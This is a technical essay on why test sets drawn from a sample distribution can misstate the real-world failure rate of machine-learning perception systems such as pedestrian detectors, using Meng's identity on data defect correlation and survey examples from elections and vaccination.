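# Target Population and Sample Distribution in the Safety Analysis of Machine-Learning Perception

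## What the target population and the development sample are

The target population distribution of a perception system is how often each condition and each input occurs where the system will operate. The sample distribution is how often each occurs in the data its developers have. The distinction comes from statistics. A pollster, for example, questions a couple of thousand voters to estimate a figure for the whole electorate. Similarly, developers of a pedestrian detector use a collection of recordings to estimate how often it will miss someone over years of driving.

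A company may use that failure rate to decide whether to put a car on the street, so safety depends partly on how closely the recordings resemble the street. Most of the literature on this question concerns automated driving, with some from rail, aviation and medical imaging.

### What a perception component does

The software of an automated vehicle has to perceive its surroundings, plan a response and control the car. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, represent perception as a triangle. Its corners are the real situation, such as a woman standing in the road; the sensory data, such as camera images and radar returns; and the concept "pedestrian", with the attributes the car needs to know, such as position, posture and movement. Sensors turn the situation into data, and an algorithm turns the data into an instance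 of the concept. Someone has to define the concept beforehand. Czarnecki and Salay count as a pedestrian anyone in the road who is neither inside a vehicle nor riding something, so a team that labels cyclists as pedestrians is measuring perception of a different concept.

The algorithm is usually a deep neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training procedure tunes them until the outputs match examples that people have labelled. Nobody writes rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so, as Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, an engineer cannot trace a missed obstacle to a faulty line of code and fix it. Some errors will always remain, so one failed test proves little, and engineers need to measure how often the network fails.

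The usual measure for pedestrian detectors is the miss rate, the share of real pedestrians that the detector fails to report. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li et al., 2023) gives the standard way of counting them. A person draws a box around each pedestrian in an image, and the detector draws its own boxes. A pedestrian counts as found if the overlap between the hand-drawn box and a detector box is more than half of the area the two cover together.

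### What a safety claim asserts

"This detector misses 1.9% of pedestrians" sounds like a fact about the detector, in the way that its weight is a fact about a camera. It is really a fact about the detector and a population of pedestrians together. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes the reason plain. A network that has stopped learning is deterministic: give it the same image twice and it returns the same answer twice, right or wrong. Whatever is random about its failures comes from the images the world happens to supply. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, therefore defines the probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs:

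$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the network $f$ gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in use. Training determines the first factor, but the second depends on where and when the network is used. The same detector can therefore have different failure rates in Lisbon in June and in northern Norway in December.

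A failure rate is therefore meaningful only if someone specifies where and when it applies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. Chinese signs are outside the conditions for which the detector's makers claim safety, so a failure rate for European roads does not cover them.

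Pai also shows how an engineer derives a required failure rate, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines twelve successive images and confirms a sign if at least six of them show one, so it misses a sign only when the network fails on seven or more. Treating the images as independent trials, Pai calculates that the network can fail on about 12.4% of individual images before the system breaches its target, and sets a stricter requirement of 10%.

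That requirement concerns the true failure rate over every image that such cameras will deliver in service. Nobody can compute this rate, because nobody knows the distribution of those images. Pai substitutes the failure rate on a test set, provided that the test data come from a representative distribution. The arithmetic that leads from the 2 in 10,000 down to the 10% cannot establish whether the test images resemble those from the airport.

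### Conditions and pixels, population and sample

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), by four engineers at Bosch, provides the most useful vocabulary for this problem. It draws two separate distinctions.

One distinction is between conditions and raw inputs. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design it to work in, such as certain roads, weather and hours. The system may face other conditions in the real world, so some authors speak separately of a target operational domain (TOD). The *ODD distribution* is how often each condition occurs, with the conditions described in words, such as rain, a junction or a person in a wheelchair. The *sensor data distribution* is how often each raw input occurs, where a raw input is a grid of pixels or a cloud of points from a laser scanner.

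Abrecht and colleagues write the ODD distribution as $\mathcal{O}_W$, where $W$ is a set of properties of the world. They write the sensor data distribution as $\mathcal{S}^k_{(X,Y|W)}$, which is the distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ for sensor $k$, given $W$. Conditioning on $W$ matters because rain changes both the world and the pixels, while an aging lens changes the pixels but not the weather. A camera and a laser scanner on one car have different sensor data distributions but can share an ODD distribution.

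Engineers need both because they reason in words while the network processes pixels. A data set can contain rain, junctions and wheelchair users in exactly the right proportions, yet its images can still differ from those the network will receive in use, because they were recorded with a different camera model or because the list of conditions left something out. Abrecht and colleagues think any description of the ODD will be incomplete, since illumination, clothing, colour and texture combine in practically endless ways. They advise using the description to decide where and when to record, and relying on recordings from real streets to capture details that nobody thought to specify. Test tracks and synthetic images are less suited to this because people have to decide what goes into them.

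The other distinction, between population and sample, applies to conditions and to raw inputs alike.

| | Target population | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions (ODD distribution) | Share of all future pedestrian encounters that will happen at night | Share of recorded encounters that happened at night |
| Raw inputs (sensor data distribution) | Every image the cars' cameras will produce in service | The images on the developers' disks |

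Developers can count the items in the right-hand column but can only estimate those in the other. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the observations behind these estimates may be few, biased or out of date.

Abrecht and colleagues conclude from this that any figure for how well a model will generalise is an approximation. It is uncertain and, "even worse", it "may have systematic differences due to sampling issues". Uncertainty and systematic differences are different kinds of error. Suppose two teams record pedestrians in the same city for a month, at randomly chosen times and places. Their miss rates will differ somewhat because each team happened to meet different people. This is random error, and it shrinks as the teams record more. If both teams instead drive only in office hours, their miss rates may agree closely,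 but both will leave out the night. This is systematic error, or bias, and another year of driving in office hours will not remove it.

"Even worse" seems right, because an analyst can gauge random error from the scatter of the results, but systematic error doesn't show up in the sample this way. Someone has to know from another source that the cars stayed in the garage after dark. Czarnecki and Salay borrow a rule from the international guide to measurement uncertainty, which says that anyone who identifies a systematic effect should correct for it and remain uncertain about whether the correction was adequate. They similarly treat accuracy on a test set as one observation that bears on performance in the field, to be weighed together with the test set's quality and representativeness.

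### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They use the *training set* to adjust the network's parameters and the *validation set* to choose between versions of the network, such as two architectures or two settings of the training procedure. They set the *test set* aside until the end, then use it to measure the network's performance. All three sets are samples, and together they make up the development data.

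Developers keep a test set apart because a network can do well on its training images by memorising them. In the lecture slides *Model Evaluation 2*, Raschka gives the textbook result that training-set error is an optimistic estimate of error on new data, while test-set error is an unbiased estimate, provided that the model and the test sample are chosen independently of each other.

The textbook result also relies on *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) *sampling*. "Identically distributed" means that every item comes from the same distribution, which must be the target population for the result to hold on the road. "Independent" means that drawing one item does not change the chances of drawing any other. Driving data fit neither condition well. A camera that records thirty frames a second produces long runs of nearly identical pictures, and Pai concedes that the twelve images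 of a runway sign are not independent at all. Pai keeps the assumption for deriving requirements but insists that engineers drop it when they verify a real system.

Another of Pai's calculations shows how much this matters. An engineer needs at least 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution to keep the measured error within 1.2 percentage points of the true error with a probability of 99.9%. A camera running at thirty frames a second collects that many frames in about fifteen minutes, but fifteen minutes of taxiing would contain very few signs, one kind of weather and one position of the sun.

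A held-out test set works well against memorisation, as long as it really is held out. Abrecht and colleagues use the term *leakage* for failures of this separation and list the ways they can happen. Nearly identical frames from one recording can land in both the training and the test set. So can different recordings of the same few streets, which is why each city in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, is assigned to only one part of the dataset. Repeated use also causes leakage, because some information about the test set gets into the model every time developers look at a test score and adjust the model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) works out how large a test set must be to stay reliable under repeated use. If each of $k$ successive submissions receives scores on a fixed number of criteria, the necessary size grows only with $\log k$. If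 the number of criteria is large (at least a constant times $\log k$), the necessary size grows with $\sqrt{k}$, which is much faster.

Testing on held-out data does not detect differences between the whole collection and the target population. Developers usually shuffle one collection and split it into training, validation and test sets, so all three have the same gaps. If the collection contains no snow, the network can pass the test, but its score doesn't measure how well it performs in snow.

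Even a careful attempt to repeat the original sampling can produce a different sample. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models were significantly less accurate on the new test sets. Abrecht and colleagues cite this experiment in their discussion of leakage, but small differences between the old and new samples seem a likelier cause than years of tuning to the old test sets. Tuning should have made accuracy fall most for the newer models, and it fell less for them than for the older ones.

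The ranking of the models, however, hardly changed. Moritz Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that, in general, rankings carry over from one data set to another to a surprising degree, but accuracy figures do not. This helps a researcher who wants the better of two models, but a safety engineer needs the accuracy figure itself.

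### Risk in machine learning and risk in safety

Machine learning has its own notion of risk, and the target population is already in it. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, sets out the standard theory. A loss function $L$ assigns a penalty to each prediction according to how far it is from the truth. The risk of a model $h$ is its expected loss over the true distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, which nobody has. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the $m$ examples in hand, a procedure known as *empirical risk minimisation*:

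$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(h(X),Y)\right] \qquad R_{\text{emp}}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i),y_i)$$

If the examples are drawn i.i.d. from the true distribution and the family of candidate models is not too complex, the second quantity approaches the first as $m$ grows.

Varshney accepts the mathematics but doubts that it is enough for safety. The examples may come from a different distribution, possibly one that nobody can identify. Even if they come from the right one, they may include no cases from regions where inputs are rare. The model's behaviour there depends on the learning method's inductive bias, because there are no data to correct it. The theory also concerns long-run averages, whereas a system in service handles a finite number of cases, and its average loss on them may be higher than its true risk.

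Standard loss functions treat all examples alike. Safety engineers, however, usually define risk as the product of exposure (how often a situation arises) and severity (how bad the outcome is), so a rare disaster can carry as much risk as a frequent nuisance. Abrecht and colleagues observe that the data distribution reflects only exposure. Mistaking a person for a piece of road and mistaking a bus for a truck are both classification errors, but the first can kill. Developers have to add severity themselves, either by giving dangerous errors a larger weight in the loss function or by adding extra copies or recordings of dangerous situations to the data. Abrecht and colleagues describe the second method as an "adjusted exposure".

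Extra recordings of this kind deliberately make the sample differ from the population, which is often sensible for training. But if the test set comes from the same enriched pool, its unweighted average no longer estimates the failure rate on the road. Wiesbrock says that test cases should be drawn at random from the population, or that the analyst should weight the results using an accurate model of the population. Abrecht and colleagues recommend some test sets that are deliberately not i.i.d., for example to find out how a particular factor affects performance. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the two kinds of test set serve different purposes. A test set made up entirely of half-hidden children at dusk is well suited to checking whether the detector can see them, but it can't be used alone to estimate how many pedestrians the detector will miss in a year.

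### Where the sample fits among other safety concerns

An unrepresentative sample is only one thing that can make a perception network unsafe. Abrecht and colleagues call any source of a weakness in the network a *safety concern*. The weakness may have no effect until some condition in the world triggers it. The network then produces a wrong output, which may or may not make the car behave dangerously. In their example, the concern is that the training data contained nothing like a new road sign that orders drivers to stop. When the car encounters the sign, the network misclassifies it and the car may drive on. If the network classifies it as a different sign that also means stop, the error does no harm.

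They identify fourteen concerns and group them by origin.

| Origin | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | An ODD too complex to specify fully; insufficient coverage of it; distribution shift over time |
| Data preparation | Leakage; poor labels; data biases; domain mismatch (for instance, a different camera in the data and in the car) |
| The network | Side effects of design choices in training; unreliable estimates of its own uncertainty; brittleness under small changes to the input; incomprehensibility |
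| Analysis and evaluation | Gaps between what developers intend, specify and build; metrics that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

An earlier list, from 2020, had nine concerns, one of which was that the data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world. The new list splits this concern into four: the limits of specifying the ODD, insufficient coverage, data biases and domain mismatch. The split is useful because the remedies differ. For example, more varied recording can improve coverage but doesn't fix a mismatched camera. Some concerns would remain even with a perfect sample. A brittle network is still brittle when its test set represents the road accurately, although such a test set would show how often the brittleness matters.

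### A detector by day and by night

A hypothetical pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. Where it will operate, 90% of encounters with pedestrians happen by day and 10% at night. The developers recorded mostly in working hours, and their test set is 98% day and 2% night.

| | Miss rate | Share of target population | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 90% | 98% |
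| Night | 10% | 10% | 2% |

The numbers in the example are invented, but real detectors show the same pattern. Li and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on images from four data sets. The average miss rate was about 17% by day for both men and women, and rose at night to 33% for men and 37% for women. The rate roughly doubled, so the tenfold difference in the example is larger than the one they measured. The example's detector is also much better overall than those they tested.

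Night scenes can make up even less than 2% of a data set. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) examined the data sets that researchers use for a related task, predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross. In JAAD, 3 of 347 clips (under 1%) show night-time, and in PIE none do. In Li and colleagues' pool, about a quarter of the labelled images were taken at night, largely because one of the four data sets they chose consists entirely of night scenes. These proportions depend on when people recorded and which data sets researchers chose, so they do not measure how often drivers meet pedestrians in the dark.

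The detector's true miss rate is the average of its day and night rates, with each weighted by its share of the target population:

$$0.90 \times 1\% + 0.10 \times 10\% = 1.90\%$$

The test set applies its own shares to the same two rates:

$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 10\% = 1.18\%$$

The 1.18% is an expected value. Any one test set with this mix of day and night would give a figure somewhat above or below it, depending on which pedestrians the developers happened to record.

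## Why more data does not remove systematic error

Recording more encounters won't close the gap between the example's 1.18% and the true miss rate of 1.90% if the developers keep recording mostly in working hours.

### Bias and variance

Let $p$ be the true miss rate, $\hat{p}$ the rate measured on one test set, and $m$ the average of $\hat{p}$ over many test sets collected in the same way. Then

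$$\hat{p} - p = (\hat{p} - m) + (m - p)$$

The term $\hat{p} - m$ changes from one test set to the next. The term $m - p$ is the same for all of them, and it is the bias. Statisticians usually judge an estimate by its mean squared error (MSE), the average of $(\hat{p} - p)^2$ over many test sets. Squaring the right-hand side produces a cross term, $2(m-p)(\hat{p}-m)$, which averages to zero because deviations from an average cancel out. That leaves

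$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{(m-p)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p}-m)^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

For $n$ independent encounters, the variance is $m(1-m)/n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The bias does not depend on $n$. In the example, it is 1.18 − 1.90 = −0.72 percentage points.

| | 1,000 encounters | 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.72 points | −0.72 points |
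| Standard error (square root of the variance) | 0.34 points | 0.034 points |
| 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) | ±0.67 points | ±0.07 points |
| Typical 95% interval | 0.51% to 1.85% | 1.11% to 1.25% |
| Square root of the MSE | 0.80 points | 0.72 points |
| Random encounters that would do as well | about 290 | about 360 |

A hundred times as much data cuts the margin by a factor of ten but reduces the typical error only from 0.80 points to 0.72. The interval also becomes less likely to contain the true value of 1.90%. With 1,000 encounters, the typical interval ends just short of that value, but results vary enough that about four test sets in ten would produce an interval containing it. With 100,000 encounters, the true value is 21 standard errors from the typical estimate, and practically no interval contains it.

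The last row of the table gives the *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error (MSE). (In a simple random sample, every encounter in the target population has the same chance of selection.) A random sample of size $k$ has no bias and a variance of $p(1-p)/k$, so the effective size is $p(1-p)$ divided by the MSE. The first thousand encounters give an effective size of about 290. The next 99,000 add about 65, and any number of further encounters would add less than one in total.

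A sample of 360 random encounters would also be unsatisfactory. It would contain about seven misses, so the resulting interval would be wide. But that width would accurately reflect the uncertainty in the estimate, unlike the narrow interval from the 100,000 encounters, which does not account for systematic error.

### Meng's identity

The example is easy because its true rates are made up. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an expression for the error that holds for any sample, however it was collected. The work began when an agency asked him whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or an administrative data set covering 80% of it.

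Suppose the target population consists of $N$ encounters, numbered $j = 1, \dots, N$. Let $G_j$ equal 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian in encounter $j$ and 0 otherwise. Let $R_j$ equal 1 if encounter $j$ is in the test set and 0 otherwise. The true miss rate is the average of $G$ over the whole population, $\bar{G}_N$. The measured rate, $\bar{G}_n$, is the number of misses in the test set divided by the size of the test set:

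$$\bar{G}_n = \frac{\sum_j R_j G_j}{\sum_j R_j} = \frac{\overline{RG}}{\bar{R}}$$

The bars on the right are averages over the population, which come from dividing the top and bottom by $N$. The average of $R$ is simply $n/N$, the fraction of the population in the sample, written $f$. Subtracting the true rate gives

$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \frac{\overline{RG} - \bar{R}\,\bar{G}_N}{\bar{R}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

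because the average of a product minus the product of the averages is the covariance. A covariance equals the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for a fraction $f$ of cases and 0 for the rest is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting that for $R$ gives Meng's identity:

$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

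Meng calls $\rho$ the *data defect correlation*: the correlation, across the population, between whether an encounter is in the sample and whether it is a miss. The middle factor depends on how much of the population the developers recorded, and $\sigma_G$ depends on how much the outcome varies. If the detector missed everyone or no one, $\sigma_G$ would be zero and a single encounter would be enough to determine the miss rate.

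The derivation uses only algebra and assumes neither randomness nor a statistical model, so the identity holds exactly for any single test set as well as on average.

In the example, suppose the fleet will have 10 million encounters with pedestrians and the developers recorded 100,000, so that $f$ is 1%. The middle factor is then $\sqrt{99}$, or 9.95, and $\sigma_G$ is $\sqrt{0.019 \times 0.981}$, or 0.137. An error of −0.72 points corresponds to a correlation of about −0.0053, which most researchers would round to zero. In simple random samples, the correlation averages zero and typically differs from it by $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, about 0.0003 here. The developers' correlation is about 17 times larger in magnitude.

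Meng generalises this comparison by dividing the error by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size, which leaves only $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$. If $\rho$ stays fixed while the population grows, the error grows relative to what random sampling would have given. Meng calls this the *Law of Large Populations*. Under random sampling, $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the population size cancels. A pollster who selects people at random therefore needs no larger a sample for a large country than for a small one.

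Setting the mean squared error equal to that of a random sample gives a formula for the effective sample size, very nearly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

With $f$ at 1% and $\rho$ at −0.0053 it gives 360 again.

An analyst cannot calculate $\rho$ from the test set, because every encounter in it has $R_j = 1$ and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Meng notes that this is to be expected, since anyone who could calculate $\rho$ from the sample could work out the exact error and subtract it without knowing anything about how the sample was obtained.

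### Surveys with a known answer

After an election or a vaccination campaign, the true population value becomes known, so statisticians can solve the identity for $\rho$. Meng did this for the 2016 US presidential election with a large survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, and found a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and intending to vote for Donald Trump. He then considered pooling the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which he roughly guessed had reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the 2.3 million responses would estimate Trump's share about as well as a simple random sample of 400. A conventional calculation gives a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but the effective sample size of 400 implies about 5.

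If Trump's supporters respond to a poll at a rate of 0.95% and everyone else at 1.05%, the correlation between supporting Trump and responding is about −0.005, and a tied race appears in the data as Trump trailing 47.5% to 52.5%. Few pollsters would notice such a small difference in willingness to answer. Meng warns that more data makes us more confident in this kind of wrong result.

The 2.3 million figure came from a thought experiment, but real surveys have failed in the same way. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

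| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per two-week wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the 250,000 weekly responses from Facebook users gave an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have given. The Axios–Ipsos survey's intervals contained the official figure in 10 waves out of 11. That survey recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to those without internet access, so it reached people whom online surveys normally miss. The Facebook survey under-represented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 percentage points. This can't fully explain the error, because the Census Bureau corrected its estimate for education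 and race and was still 14 points too high.

Small surveys can also be biased. Bradley and colleagues examined three more surveys of small to medium size, and two missed the benchmark. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, a German study, found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the true vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59, with a median error of 9.8 percentage points.

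In the most recent case, *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated Meng's analysis for the 2024 election, using 60,000 respondents to the same survey series. The survey's organisers had matched the sample to the US adult population by drawing adults from census data and finding the most similar person to each in a pool of volunteers, by gender, race and other traits. The sample still included too few Trump supporters. Among people confirmed to have voted, the correlation was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, yet each was only about as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22. The largest, from Texas, had an effective size of 19, while Wyoming's 88 respondents had an effective size of 17.

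Chooi also tried using the 2016 correlation to correct the 2024 figures in advance. The typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias had hardly changed in eight years, but Chooi warns that it could change. The correction also required an earlier election with a known result, and a team testing its first pedestrian detector has no equivalent.

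How useful a biased sample is also depends on what it is used to estimate. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, studied the Facebook survey in India, which received about 25,000 responses a week. Those responses were only as informative as two random responses for estimating the vaccination rate, but as informative as about 1,900 for estimating the change in that rate from one week to the next. If a survey overstates the rate by 39 points in both weeks, the errors cancel and the estimated change is correct.

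Something similar helps explain why rankings of models carry over between data sets better than accuracy figures do. If a skewed test set understates the miss rates of two detectors by the same amount, the better one still ranks higher. But the amounts can differ. Suppose a new version of the example's detector halves the daytime miss rate to 0.5% and doubles the night rate to 20%. On the test set, where 2% of encounters are at night, the expected miss rate falls from 1.18% to 0.89%. On the road it rises from 1.90% to 2.45%. Going by the test result, the developers would ship the new version and think they had made the car safer.

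### When the labels are wrong

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, object to this use of Meng's identity. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that computing the data defect correlation from the total error attributes errors from other sources to selection.

They give two deliberately silly examples in which the correlation does not reflect how well the sample was selected. In the first, an interviewer visits a random sample of a population that is half vaccinated, but is so intimidating that everybody claims to have had the vaccine. The total error is 50 percentage points, so the identity gives a large correlation even though the selection was flawless. In the second, only vaccinated people respond, but the question is so confusing that half of them answer it backwards. The survey gives the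 correct figure of 50%, so the identity gives a correlation of zero even though the sample excluded half the population.

Meng had said that the identity applies only if the recorded values can be trusted. Bradley and colleagues concede that their version also picks up measurement error, and treat it as a general index of data quality. Reinhart and Tibshirani reject even that description, and their examples seem to me to settle the narrower point that the index does not diagnose selection, since it can be zero for a terrible sample. The dispute matters for the vaccine case because the three surveys asked different questions. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" as one of the answers. People may find it easier to admit to being unvaccinated when they can say yes to something, but nobody knows how much of the 17 points comes from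 wording.

For a perception system, the labels, such as hand-drawn boxes, take the place of the respondents' answers. Let $\bar{G}^*_n$ be the miss rate calculated from those labels and $\bar{G}_n$ the rate that perfect labels would give on the same images. The total error then has two parts:

$$\bar{G}^*_n - \bar{G}_N = \underbrace{(\bar{G}^*_n - \bar{G}_n)}_{\text{labelling}} + \underbrace{(\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N)}_{\text{selection}}$$

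Meng's identity describes only the selection part of the error. If annotators drew boxes so loosely that 0.73% of correct detections failed the overlap test and counted as misses, the example's detector would have a measured miss rate of about 2.62% instead of 1.90% on a perfectly random sample. Applying the identity would wrongly attribute the difference to selection. On the skewed daytime test set, the same loose boxes would raise the expected miss rate from 1.18% to 1.90%, which is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel. Better annotation would then make the estimate less accurate.

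If annotators overlook a pedestrian entirely, there is no labeled box to compare with the detector's output, so the encounter drops out of the count. This is selection in Meng's sense. It is likely to be harmful, because the annotator and the detector may both miss a pedestrian in dark clothing at the edge of the headlights. The dropped encounters would then disproportionately be ones the detector missed.

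Labelling errors can also be related to other defects in the data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found that 28.1% of test pages with a wrong or doubtful label had a duplicate in the training set, compared with 36.1% of correctly labelled pages. When defects are related in this way, repairing one changes the effect of the other, so an analyst can't estimate their effects separately and add them up.

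More data does not fix these errors if the annotators keep working in the same way. Dempsey (2020), in *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts*, makes the same argument about COVID-19 testing in the United States. People with symptoms were more likely to be tested, tests sometimes gave wrong results, and expanding testing capacity could not fully fix either problem. The estimate of the share of people infected from millions of tests was about as accurate as one from a small random sample would have been.

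Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the correlation is also hard to interpret, even when every answer is accurate. They model a population in which one group is both keener on vaccines and more likely to respond. As more people get vaccinated, the correlation rises, although nobody's chance of responding has changed. Similarly, on a test set, $\rho$ depends on both the data and the detector. A detector that missed 1.9% of pedestrians both by day and by night would have no bias on the example's test set, even though the set has too few night encounters. So a team that has certified a data set for one network cannot assume that it is equally safe for measuring the next.

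### Do image test sets have a statistical foundation?

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) draw a much stronger conclusion from Meng's work. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images*, they argue that there is "little statistical foundation" for judging a vision model on withheld test images, and that no data set will ever be large enough to change this.

Safety engineers tolerate so little failure, Goldman and Tsotsos argue, that an estimate of a model's error has to be very precise. A road vehicle, for example, should fail no more than once in 100 million hours of driving. They define the target population as every image the model could receive. For a camera with a resolution of 1200 by 1200 pixels, a conservative lower bound on the population's size $N$ is $10^{400}$ different pictures. Nobody has a list of these images from which to draw at random,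 so developers pick categories and fill them from search engines or their own cameras. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling and have distrusted it for decades. Models also tend to do worse on images from outside their own data set, which Goldman and Tsotsos take as evidence that whether an image is selected is correlated with the model's accuracy on it.

They then apply Meng's formula. Under random selection, the correlation would be close to zero. Without it, all that mathematics guarantees is an upper limit. If the sample is less than half the population, and taking accuracy to be near 50%, which gives the largest variance,

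$$\rho^2 \le \frac{n}{N-n} = \frac{f}{1-f}$$

Substituting this limit into the mean squared error cancels the sample size and leaves $\text{MSE} \le \sigma_G^2 \le 1/4$, which allows an error of 50 percentage points no matter how many images anyone tests. To get a more informative result, Goldman and Tsotsos assume a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists would call small. They calculate that the developers would then have to test half of the population to bring the typical error down to 5 points, or $5 \times 10^{19}$ images for a population of $10^{20}$.

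The figure of half the population is unsound because it holds the correlation at 0.1 as the sample grows, although the correlation changes with sample size. Their own upper limit rules out a correlation of 0.1 in small samples. A correlation of 0.1 means $\rho^2 = 0.01$, and $f/(1-f)$ reaches 0.01 only when $f$ is about 1%, so the correlation cannot be 0.1 in a smaller sample. With a billion images from a population of $10^{20}$, the limit is about 0.000003, some thirty thousand times smaller than the value they assume. For a detector that misses few pedestrians, the limit is looser in one direction, but it still falls towards zero with $f$. Meng warns about this problem and gives the limit for a 1% sample as 0.1005.

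The limit of 50 points is correct, but it describes a case in which the collector picks only images that the model gets right, or only images that it gets wrong. An analyst can rule this case out by knowing where the cars drove and seeing both hits and misses in the results, but not without assuming anything about selection.

It helps to write the bias in a way that does not involve the correlation. Let $\pi_j$ be the chance that encounter $j$ ends up in the sample, and $\bar{\pi}$ the average chance. Averaging $\text{Cov}(R,G)/f$ over everything that might have happened during collection replaces $R$ by $\pi$ and $f$ by $\bar{\pi}$:

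$$\text{bias} = \text{Cov}\left(\frac{\pi}{\bar{\pi}},\, G\right)$$

Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, use a version of this covariance to classify methods of correcting biased samples. The ratio $\pi/\bar{\pi}$ is an encounter's relative chance of selection. In the example, dividing shares of the test set by shares of the population gives 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, for daytime encounters and 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, for night ones. The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, and the average relative chance is always 1:

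$$0.90 \times 1.089 \times 1\% + 0.10 \times 0.2 \times 10\% - 1 \times 1.90\% = -0.72\%$$

Neither $n$ nor $N$ appears in this formula. Recording a hundred times as much data in the same way multiplies every $\pi_j$ by a hundred but leaves their ratios unchanged, so the bias does not change. This is the central, correct point in Goldman and Tsotsos's argument. But a very large population does not increase the bias either. If the fleet had $10^{20}$ encounters and the developers recorded a billion of them, still 98% by day, the bias would again be −0.72 points, and the correlation behind it would be less than two ten-millionths.

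The size of the bias depends on whether the encounters that developers tend to leave out are also the ones on which the detector tends to fail. A company that records only on Tuesdays has a non-random sample, since the other six days have no chance of selection, but its estimate may be nearly right because pedestrians look much the same on other days. If the example's developers had recorded 8% of their encounters at night instead of 2%, the bias would have been −0.18 points. The bias can also make the model look worse than it is, although Goldman and Tsotsos say it always makes the model look better. A test set that is half night would give an expected miss rate of 5.5%, nearly three times the true figure.

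This also explains why Meng's law fits the elections so well. Chooi's state samples contained similar fractions of the voters, between 0.02% and 0.06%, and Trump supporters were reluctant to respond in every state. Similar fractions and similar relative chances of responding imply similar correlations, and therefore similar effective sample sizes. Applying an election's correlation of −0.005 to a camera would make sense only if the sampled fractions matched and the two kinds of selection were equally damaging.

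Goldman and Tsotsos give indirect evidence that selection is damaging for images. Models lose accuracy on new collections, as they did on the rebuilt ImageNet test sets. But this compares one collection with another, and neither is a random sample of what a car will meet, so the drop doesn't measure how far either score is from the model's accuracy on the road.

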